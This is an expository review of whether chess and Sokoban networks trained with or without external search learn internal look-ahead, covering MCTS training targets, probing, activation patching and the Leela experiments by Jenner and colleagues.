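# Learned look-ahead inside neural networks trained with external search

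## External search, look-ahead inside a network, and how researchers test for it

A neural network has learned look-ahead if it represents specific future moves internally and uses them to choose its present move, without having been programmed to do so. Researchers have studied this mainly in game-playing systems. In many of the strongest of these systems, a neural network judges positions while a separate hand-written program explores possible continuations, calling the network at each new position it reaches. This exploration is called external search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018, uses external search to play chess, shogi and Go. Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source recreation of AlphaZero and one of the strongest chess engines, also uses it. Researchers want to know whether the network learns to search even though the outside program already does.

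There is some reason to suspect that a network trained with external search learns to look ahead on its own. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, played Atari video games well even when it chose its actions using the network alone. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took this as a sign that the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". But the benefit of search is a good move, and a network could learn to choose good moves without searching.

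### One chess position, with and without search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give an example position in which White has exactly one winning move: the knight goes to the square g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, checkmate. These three moves are the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. (A "move" here is one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply.)

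Leela's network processes the board through 15 layers. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are activations. The network is a transformer, the design used for language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can examine what it stores on g6 or h4. The layers feed two outputs. The policy network, or policy head, gives a probability for each legal move. The value network, or value head, gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In the example, a good policy network puts most of its probability on the knight move and a good value network gives White a high chance of winning, but the rook appears in neither output.

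External search plays out the continuation. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its steps. The program starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high average evaluation so far, or rarely tried moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once and carries the resulting value back up the line, flipping the sign at each move because what is good for White is bad for Black. In the example, the program would try the knight move, the capture and the rook move on its own copy of the board, and score the checkmate exactly from the rules of chess. After many rounds of search, it plays the move it has visited most. These visit counts are also the policy network's training target.

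The network is still strong without the external search program. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a recent Leela network by playing the policy head's top-ranked move, which takes one forward pass per turn. It reached a rating of 2374 Elo and solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. When they instead evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the move with the best value, it reached 2466 Elo and solved 97.2%, but needed about 20 forward passes per turn. This second method is an external search one move deep. The policy head's results are harder to explain because, with no external search and a fixed number of layers, the network has to choose a sacrifice whose benefit appears only two moves later.

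### Recall, look-ahead, internal search and planning

Perhaps the network only recognises a pattern. A knight sacrifice near the enemy king may resemble winning sacrifices among the many positions it processed in training. Jenner and colleagues mention that a network could select a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, purely from its geometry on the current board. If the network relies only on recall, disturbing what it computes about h4 should do no more harm than disturbing what it computes about some other square. The network should also still favour the sacrifice after a small change that spoils the mate but leaves the position looking much the same. However, a memorised pattern could span several moves, with the sacrifice and the mate stored as a unit, and a network using such a pattern might pass some of the tests for look-ahead.

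Look-ahead here means that the network represents specific future moves and that its choice of the present move depends on them. To show both, an experimenter has to find the rook move in the activations while the network is still choosing White's first move, and then show that damaging this information makes the knight move less likely. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but settled for this broader notion. It is compatible with more than one algorithm. The network might start with an attractive checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might go through candidate first moves and judge each by its follow-up. Jenner said the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

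In internal search, the network itself looks ahead along several lines of play, evaluates them and compares them. Researchers can test for this using positions with two winning first moves. If the network compares lines, disturbing its representation of one of them should leave its evaluation high, because the other still wins. Disturbing both should lower the evaluation by more than the two separate effects added together. Jenner described to Filan an informal trial on a few puzzles that showed this pattern, but the team had no easy way to find many such puzzles and never ran a full experiment. In a related test, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether the network switches to the alternative line when the experimenter corrupts the squares that matter to the first.

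For planning, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. They then say what would count as evidence for each:

- for forming plans, internal representations of future actions or of their effects on the environment;
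- for evaluating them, signs that the agent drops or improves bad plans;
- for acting on them, a change in behaviour when the experimenter changes the plan.

An agent can meet these conditions by searching internally, but it can also meet them by drafting a single route, detecting a fault in it and repairing it. Look-ahead alone is not enough, because its definition doesn't require evaluation. Bush and colleagues accordingly say that Jenner's team found evidence of look-ahead in chess but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

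Some researchers test for planning by measuring behaviour instead of examining the network's internals. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They tested whether a network generalised to new situations, learned from little data, and performed better with more thinking time. Bush and colleagues object that complicated learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour. Behavioural tests therefore can't settle what happens inside the network, though a network that gains nothing from extra thinking time would be a poor candidate for planning.

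Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, use "internal search" in another sense. They trained a language model to write out a search tree as text before naming its move. The name is reasonable because no outside controller takes part, but the model runs a new forward pass for each token it writes, and it learned from examples of written-out search trees. Below, the term refers only to search that arises in a network's activations without being explicitly taught.

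### The three systems

The best evidence comes from three systems, each with a different relationship to external search. Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network that was trained, with supervised learning, on the output of a tree search that used an earlier network. They removed the external search for their experiments.

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero is not given the rules to use in its search, so it trains a dynamics network that takes a hidden state (the network's own summary of the situation) and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The tree search runs on these predictions. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) interpreted the hidden states in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines how accurate the learned model is and how far it supports planning.

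The comparison case is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design introduced by Guez and colleagues. It learns from reward, with no explicit model of the environment (model-free reinforcement learning), and it both trains and plays without search. Bush and colleagues examined one such agent, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered another DRC network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

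| System | What it learned from | Search in training | Search in play | What researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela chess network | Results of tree search run with an earlier network | Yes, to produce the training data | Yes in the full engine; removed for the experiments on look-ahead | Activations on each square during one forward pass |
| MuZero | Move choices of its own tree search, game outcomes, rewards | Yes: 800 simulations per search in board games, 50 in Atari | Yes, with the same numbers | Hidden states and accuracy of the dynamics network |
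| DRC Sokoban agent | Reward | None | None | Activations that represent future steps and box pushes |

If the network in the last row plans despite being trained without any search, then training on search results is not necessary for planning to emerge. However, the three systems do not form a controlled experiment, because they play different games and have different architectures. The Sokoban network also repeats its computation several times before each step, which a single pass through Leela's 15 layers does not allow.

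### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read one fact from a network's activations. In the example position, the fact might be that White's next move after this one lands on h4. The experimenter collects activations from thousands of puzzles, trains the probe on most of them, and checks whether it predicts the right square on the rest.

A probe may score well because it works out the future moves itself rather than reading them from the network. In a forced line, the current board largely determines those moves, so a powerful enough classifier could learn to predict them from the board. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with a baseline. Bush and colleagues, whose simplest probes have 160 parameters, also trained baseline probes on the raw picture of the board. Jenner and colleagues trained their own probe on both Leela and a copy of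 Leela with random weights. It reached 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on the copy.

Even with baselines, a probe may find information that the network never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates the gap in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations of image patches that contained objects, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches did influence the answer, although the probe could barely read the count there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. *Open Problems in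 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming these by intervening on the network.

### Reading log odds

The chess studies use log odds to measure how much damage an intervention does. For a move with probability *p*, the log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives log odds of 0, so a fall of 1.5 from there lowers the probability to 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18%. A fall of 1.88 lowers it from 50% to 13%.

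The same fall in log odds changes a probability by a different number of percentage points depending on where it starts. A fall of 1.5 takes a move from 90% to 67%, but from 10% to about 2%. In both cases the odds shrink to a little over a fifth of their original value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer scales of this kind because most intervention effects are additive on them, whereas raw probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

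### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from an altered input. In the example, the experimenter makes a second version of the position, changed at h6 so that the knight move no longer wins. The network runs on both versions, then on the original again. During this third run, the experimenter overwrites the activations on h4 at one layer with those from the altered run and lets the computation continue. If the log odds of the knight move fall sharply, h4 held information that the network needed. Repeating this for every square and layer shows where the important information is.

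The result depends on how the position is altered. If the change put a black pawn where it could capture on g6, even a crude rule would reject the sacrifice, and the map would show where crude rules operate. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker chess network to help select the changes. They generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move below 10% while hardly lowering the weak network's rating of it, then chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. This method favours changes that matter for a subtle reason, but it does not guarantee that the reason is look-ahead. Jenner conceded to Filan that the interventions, unlike the probe, need some interpretation before they count as evidence about future moves.

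*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of how to corrupt the input and how to measure the effect could lead to different conclusions. It also reported tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into abnormal behaviour. Patching altered activations into the original run tests whether the information was necessary, while patching original activations into the altered run tests whether it was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two as interchangeable. The chess experiment above tests necessity. It can miss information that the network spreads over many components, as Cruz points out, so a small effect on one square does not show that a future move plays no part.

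### Ablation

Ablation sets a component to zero to see what it contributes. In Leela the usual target is an attention head, a component that moves information between squares. The network has 360 heads, and each has a grid of 64 × 64 weights, one for each pair of squares. An experimenter can set to zero only the weight through which one head carries information from h4 to g6, then measure how far the log odds of the knight move fall. This is more precise than replacing everything stored on a square, and it tests the more specific claim that information about the later rook move reaches the place where the network selects the earlier knight move.

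Zero ablation can mislead because zero may be a value the component never takes in normal running. The network can then fail because its later layers receive unfamiliar input, whether or not the removed information mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Because networks are easy to break, it also helps to compare the effect with that of other ablations, such as zeroing all the other weights in the same head. Jenner told Filan that subtracting a probe's direction from Leela's activations often ruined its play, but that other, arbitrary changes could do as much harm.

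Redirecting a network's behavior is stronger evidence of look-ahead than disrupting it. If an experimenter writes a different future move into the activations and the network then follows the new course, general damage is an unlikely cause. Jenner had no result of this kind for Leela, but Bush and colleagues got one for the Sokoban agent by adding the directions their probes had learned to its activations, which steered it onto a longer route than it would otherwise have taken.

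## How search results become a network's training target

AlphaZero generates its own training data by playing against itself. A tree search chooses every move, and the network then trains to reproduce the search's output in one forward pass. The improved network guides the search in later games, so the search produces better training targets. Whether a network benefits from looking ahead on its own depends on what it is trained to output.

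### The search, one simulation at a time

AlphaZero inherited its search from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the procedure in full. For each move *a* from a position *s* in its tree, the program stores four numbers:

- the visit count *N*(*s*,*a*), which is how often it has tried the move;
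- the total value *W*(*s*,*a*) of the positions it reached that way;
- the mean value *Q*(*s*,*a*) = *W*(*s*,*a*)/*N*(*s*,*a*);
- the prior *P*(*s*,*a*), which is the probability that the policy network gives the move.

A search consists of many simulations. Each one begins with selection: the program starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest *Q*(*s*,*a*) + *U*(*s*,*a*) until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. *U* is a bonus for exploration:

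*U*(*s*,*a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √(Σ<sub>b</sub> *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

The sum runs over all moves *b* from the position, and the constant *c* controls how widely the program explores. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and its mean value matters more.

Expansion and evaluation come next. The program runs the network once on the new position and adds the legal moves to the tree, with visit counts of zero and the policy head's probabilities as priors. The value head estimates the position's value, *v*, between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). If the game has ended, the program uses the actual result instead. Finally, in the back-up, the program returns along the path it took, adding 1 to each move's visit count and *v* to its total value, with the sign set for the side making the move. It then recalculates each move's mean value.

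Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and let *c* be 1. Suppose also that after 100 simulations the moves have 20, 50 and 30 visits, in proportion to their priors. The three bonuses are then almost equal, at just under 0.1, so the next visit depends on the mean values. If those are 0.30 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.14 for C, the next visit goes to A, although the policy network gave B the highest prior. If the means stay near these levels, A, B and C will have roughly 600, 150 and 50 visits after 800 simulations, and *Q* + *U* will be about 0.31 for all three.

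Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, describe a chess endgame in which Leela's search corrected an error by its policy network. Moving the queen to g1 wins, while moving it to a1 only draws. The policy network gave a1 a slightly higher probability than g1 (0.107 against 0.097). But the value network rated the position at 0.35 after g1 and 0.01 after a1, and within a few simulations g1 had the best evaluation.

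### From visit counts to a loss

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. The program divides each move's visits by the total to get the search probabilities, written π. In the example, these are 0.75 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.06 for C. During training, AlphaZero picks its move at random according to these probabilities, so that its games vary. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, so that the search may try moves to which the network gives low priors.

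At the end of the game, the rules give an outcome *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the side to move. Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets, π and *z*. Writing *p* for the policy head's probabilities and θ for the network's weights, the loss is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> ln *p*<sub>a</sub> + *k*‖θ‖²

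The squared error fits the value head to the game's outcome. The middle term, the cross-entropy, fits the policy head to the visit counts. The last term penalizes large weights, and the constant *k* sets its strength.

For the three moves above, the cross-entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.2 + 0.19 ln 0.5 + 0.06 ln 0.3), or about 1.41. It can't fall below about 0.70, because the target spreads its probability over several moves. The network reaches that minimum when it outputs exactly 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. Gradient descent moves the output toward the target by raising the score for A and lowering the scores for B and C, each in proportion to the gap between target and output. In the chess run, AlphaZero played 44 million games and took 700,000 training steps, each on 4,096 positions.

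The quality of the target depends on the quality of the search. In another of Haque's endgames, the policy network narrowly preferred a pawn move that wins, but the value network gave a higher rating to a king move that only draws. The search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700. Training on an 800-simulation search of this position would have shifted the policy network away from the winning move.

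Leela's networks have the same two targets, as Sandmann and colleagues describe. The network that Jenner's team examined, however, learned from an earlier network's searches, so its own improvements did not feed back into its training data. MuZero also trains its policy on its search's visit counts, but its loss has further terms for the model it learns.

### Does the target reward searching inside the network?

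The policy loss compares the network's unaided output with the result of 800 simulations. In the earlier example, a knight sacrifice leads to mate by the rook on h4. A network that evaluated the sacrifice by its general appearance might give it a probability of 5%. The search would soon reach checkmate, back up a value of 1 along that line and spend most of its visits on the sacrifice. If the target probability were close to 1, the network's cross-entropy would be about 3. The network could reduce this loss by learning to recognise such sacrifices, or by working out the mating line within its forward pass. Working out the line would also help in positions that resemble nothing in the training data. Because AlphaZero's search improves along with its network, it continues to find moves that the network misses, so the training pressure remains even after the network has learned from earlier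 searches.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is the paper's Greek counterpart to *meta*, for "below"). A chess network would fit the definition if it compared several lines of play by their expected results, but probably not if it followed a single line without comparing it with others.

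Hubinger and colleagues think that games such as chess and Go favour search. A heuristic built in training has to work across all positions, whereas a search during play only has to solve the one on the board. They illustrate this with a simple model of a task with *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can apply a total amount of optimization *P*, and it costs *f*(*x*) to produce a network that does an amount *x* of its own optimization when it runs. Each situation then receives

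(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

*Risks from Learned Optimization* models when a trained network benefits from doing its own optimization. Training has a limited amount of optimization to divide among the types of task the network must handle, so the benefit grows with the number of types, *N*. In the model, internal optimization is worth adding until one more unit of it uses up *N* units of training optimization. The paper suggests that a network without built-in search, if it could learn to play chess well at all, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

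They argue that this advantage shrinks when programmers supply the search, as with hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, because the more optimization the hand-written part does, the less the learned part has to do. This argument is informal and does not follow from their formula. If the external search adds a fixed amount *h* to every situation, the total rises by *h*, but the best value of *x* does not change. External search reduces the value of internal search only if the two do overlapping work, or if the system needs to reach a certain standard and gains little by exceeding it.

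Those conditions hold better for the finished engine than for AlphaZero's policy loss. During a game, the network can miss a two-move combination because the search will usually find it. During training, however, the loss compares the network's own output with the search result, so the search doesn't correct the network's mistakes before they are scored. The argument of Hubinger and colleagues would therefore apply more directly to a system that trained its network *through* the search and scored only the final move. It still applies somewhat to chess engines, because their designers choose networks to work with search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) observe that engine builders tune value networks for fast evaluation, possibly making them less accurate. A smaller, faster network has less room for an internal search.

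The loss rewards a network for matching the search's answers, regardless of how it reaches them. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour a collection of finely tuned heuristics when developers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it. They also point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. Look-ahead along one short line seems easier to reach through small steps than a full tree search, since following a single forced reply would lower the loss on some positions.

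### What a fixed number of layers allows

A single forward pass through Leela's 15-layer network cannot repeat a full search. A search of 800 simulations would run the network about 800 times, or about 12,000 layers of computation in total. Some of this can happen in parallel, and AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions in batches of eight. But the path of a later simulation depends on the values that earlier ones returned, so the program cannot run them all at once.

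Each layer updates all 64 squares together, so the network could in principle consider several candidate moves at the same time. Its fixed depth limits the number of steps that depend on one another. To find the rook mate on h4, the network has to account for the pawn capture, which depends on the knight's arrival on g6. If each further move took one layer, a line could be at most 15 moves long. The practical limit would be lower, because the network also needs layers to work out which pieces attack which squares and to carry its conclusion back to the first move. A learned shortcut that covered several moves in one step would allow longer lines.

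Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth on small chess transformers, keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. The researchers suggest that a deeper network could carry out more steps of an iterative computation such as search. The large gain at 8 layers is consistent with this, but many other computations also need several steps. The levelling off after 16 layers is also hard to interpret, because deeper networks had to be narrower to keep the parameter count fixed, and the lower capacity of each layer may have offset the benefit of more sequential steps.

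According to Hubinger and colleagues, a limit on running time pushes training towards heuristics worked out in advance, while the ability to store and revisit intermediate results favours learned optimization. Their example is recurrent networks, which can carry a computation from one time step to the next. By this reasoning, the DRC agent that plays Sokoban is a better candidate for internal search than Leela, which does not carry activations from one turn to the next.

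### How strong the networks are without search

If a chess program's tactical skill came entirely from external search, the program should play weakly without it. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between programs with and without search. They also tested each program on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found every move of the solution. The Leela network they tested is from the same generation, T82, as the one Jenner's team studied.

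| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Policy network, one forward pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value network, applied after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero | Policy network, one forward pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value network, applied after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
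| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | Predicted value of each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network. On the usual Elo scale, the searching version would score about 96% against the policy network alone. But the policy network still solves nearly nine puzzles in ten, so it has absorbed a good deal of what search finds. Against human opponents it is also strong: Jenner and colleagues mention a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only a slightly smaller Leela policy network and reached a rating above 2600. (Lichess and tournament ratings come from different groups of players, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

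Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on the results of a different kind of search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish, a conventional engine that relies heavily on search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. Given a position and a candidate move, the network predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, it does this for each legal move, typically around 30, and picks the move with the highest estimate. It therefore uses many more forward passes than Leela's policy head, but it never receives a future position as input. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans and solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. It still finished about 400 rating points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training estimates.

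Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network cannot have solved the puzzles by memorizing whole positions. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. Their results show that it approximates the algorithm's output on new positions, but not that it does so by searching, because a new position may still contain familiar tactical patterns.

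In Go, the loss from removing search was much larger. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its policy network's top move. The network alone was close in rating to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

Tournament results combine many skills. Haque and colleagues were able to count outright errors, because for endgames with very few pieces, chess databases contain the correct result of every position. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested an early Leela network, after only 60 updates from random play, and a fully trained one. Their counts for six types of four-piece endgame, which cover about 20.6 million positions, give these error rates:

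| Network | Policy alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Fully trained | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

In these endgames, the fully trained network made fewer mistakes without search than the early network made with 400 simulations of search. Adding search to the fully trained network still removed more than 98% of its mistakes.

The pattern of those mistakes gives some evidence of how the policy works. Haque and colleagues sorted positions by the number of moves to checkmate. In endgames with a queen against a rook, search corrected every mistake when checkmate was near and failed only when it was further away, as expected of a procedure that looks a limited number of moves ahead. The policy network alone also made mistakes when checkmate was near, and its error rate was higher at distances for which the database had fewer positions. This looks more like a network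 that learned common cases well than one that searches to a fixed depth. The evidence is indirect, however, because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the database, not in Leela's training games.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on search results. The players in the tournament differed in their architecture, their training data and whether they could see earlier positions in the game. Ruoss and colleagues cite such differences when they warn against comparing the players directly. A cleaner test would be to train two identical networks on the same positions, one with search results as targets and the other with targets obtained without search, and then examine both for look-ahead.

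AlphaGo Zero's developers made a partial comparison of this kind by training a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. This network became better than the self-taught one at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. The two networks learned from different games as well as different targets, and the developers compared their play and predictions, not their activations.

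## How the Leela chess network represents and uses future moves

Jenner and colleagues examined the activations of a Leela network directly, because playing strength cannot show how a network finds its moves. They concluded that in difficult tactical positions the network represents the player's follow-up move, stores information about it in the activations for the square where the piece will land, and uses it to choose the present move. In the example from the start, White's knight goes to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. They claim that the network uses information about the rook on h4 while choosing the knight move.

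### The network

The researchers studied T82-768x15x24h, the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when they began. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The network treats each square of the board as a token, as a language model treats a word fragment, and represents each square with 768 numbers that every layer updates.

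The input gives the piece on each square, labelled as the player's own or the opponent's. The program rotates the board so that the player to move always has the same side, which means the network doesn't have to learn chess separately for each colour. Each square also comes with a fixed list of 64 ones and zeros marking the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move. Some chess geometry is therefore built in, but the list doesn't specify how each type of piece moves.

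Attention heads let distant squares exchange information in a single step. Leela's older convolutional networks passed information only between neighbouring squares. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a fact about h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1. In a transformer, each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which controls how much information one square (the query) takes from another (the key). Leela adds an unusual module, smolgen, which adjusts these weights according to the whole position. Its designers wanted distant squares to exchange more information in open positions than in blocked ones.

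The policy head turns the final activations into moves. For each square it computes two lists of 768 numbers: one for the square as a starting point (the source) and one for it as a destination (the target). The score of a move is the product of the two lists, multiplied entry by entry and summed:

score(*s* → *t*) = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> · *b*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the source list for square *s* and *b*<sub>*t*</sub> is the target list for square *t*. The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The knight move's score comes from only two squares, the one where the knight stands and g6. Information about h4 can raise that score only if some layer first carries it to one of those two squares.

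The researchers based their working hypothesis on this design. Because the network must gather information about its immediate move on that move's source and target squares, they guessed that it might store information about future moves in the same way. They would otherwise have had no particular reason to examine h4.

Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, so altering a board would have meant inventing a matching history. To avoid this, Jenner's team trained the network a little further before the experiments, until it behaved the same with or without a history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games between the two. The team had the impression that attention heads they had already interpreted kept their functions, but they did not test this systematically.

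### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

A network can handle many positions without looking ahead, so the researchers searched for positions where simple rules would probably fail. They started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each one, only a single move keeps the player's advantage. For comparison they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, less than 1/250 of the size of the main one. They kept a puzzle only if it met four conditions:

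- its principal variation has at least three moves;
- Little Demon 2 gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's own moves in that line;
- Leela gives at least 50% to every one of those moves;
- Little Demon 2 gives at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

In the example, Leela must find both the knight move and, once the pawn has captured, the rook move, while the small network must miss both. The researchers required Leela to succeed because their methods test for one specific future line. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and an experimenter wouldn't know which to look for.

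The last condition makes the line predictable. If Black had two good replies to the knight move, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, so there would be no single future move to find. The small network's confidence in the pawn capture is a check that the reply is obvious.

The filter left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, mostly by removing those the small network could solve. In a post about the paper, Jenner wrote that the team's first results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, probably because many of the puzzles could be solved by pattern matching. Removing the easier puzzles immediately made the results cleaner. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on experimental results. Still, they adopted the filter because the effects were weak, so they measured their results on the positions where look-ahead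 is easiest to find.

### Selecting the altered boards

Activation patching needs a second board for each puzzle, similar to the first but with a different best move. When the team used another puzzle from the dataset, many parts of the network appeared to matter and no particular component stood out. They got more useful results by changing a position slightly by hand so that the best move failed for a reason that was not obvious. They then automated this process with Little Demon 2.

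For each puzzle, the program tried every possible way to add a pawn on an empty square, remove a pawn, or move a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. It then selected one change as described earlier, rejecting any that lowered the small network's log odds for the original best move by more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player. For example, a change that left the enemy queen open to capture would also make Leela less likely to choose the knight move, but only because taking the queen was better.

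In the example, the program chose a change on h6. Any piece there blocks the rook's line from h4 to the black king on h8 and prevents the mate. The knight can still go to g6, and the pawn can still take it. The change therefore affects White's first move only through what happens two moves later, as a test of look-ahead requires.

### Patching one square at a time

The researchers patched each square at each layer in turn and recorded how far the log odds of the correct first move fell.

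In the knight puzzle, the most important square is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The setup explains h6 and g6, because h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ and the policy head reads the knight move's score partly from g6. Neither reason applies to h4, but the order makes sense if the network is looking ahead, because a piece on h6 determines whether the rook can give mate from h4, and the mate determines whether the knight should go to g6.

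The averages over all the puzzles show the same sequence. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, with an error of 0.04. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55. A move that starts at 50% would drop to 13% with a reduction of 1.88, but only to 37% with a reduction of 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

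The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first move's target matters most. This timing is evidence against an explanation without look-ahead. Leela also scores moves that could land on h4 immediately, so a patch there might raise the score of one of those moves and reduce the knight's share of the probability. But that effect should be strongest in the last layers, just before the policy head uses that square's activations.

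The network seems to store much less information about the future move on the move's source square (d4 in the example, where the rook starts). Jenner's team could not explain this. They saw the same preference for target squares with the first move.

Patching the third move's target square also had an unusually large effect on the value head's log odds of a win, as it did on the policy head's log odds of the correct move. This would be expected if the look-ahead happens in the shared layers, because both heads are small and read from the same 15 layers. It also makes it less likely that the main result comes from a peculiarity in how the policy head scores moves.

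### The attention head that links the rook move to the knight move

If information about the rook move is stored on h4 in layer 10 and the policy head later reads g6, something has to move that information from h4 to g6. To find it, the researchers patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

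In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, this weight carries information from h4 to g6. The paper describes the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move to an earlier one.

To test this, the team set that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights the network computes in a forward pass, and left everything else unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing all the other 4,095 weights in the head had a much smaller effect. Jenner also told Filan that switching off an arbitrary other head does very little.

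This intervention leaves everything stored on h4 in place and only stops L12H12 from passing it to g6, so the result supports the claim that the network's choice of present move depends on the future move it represents.

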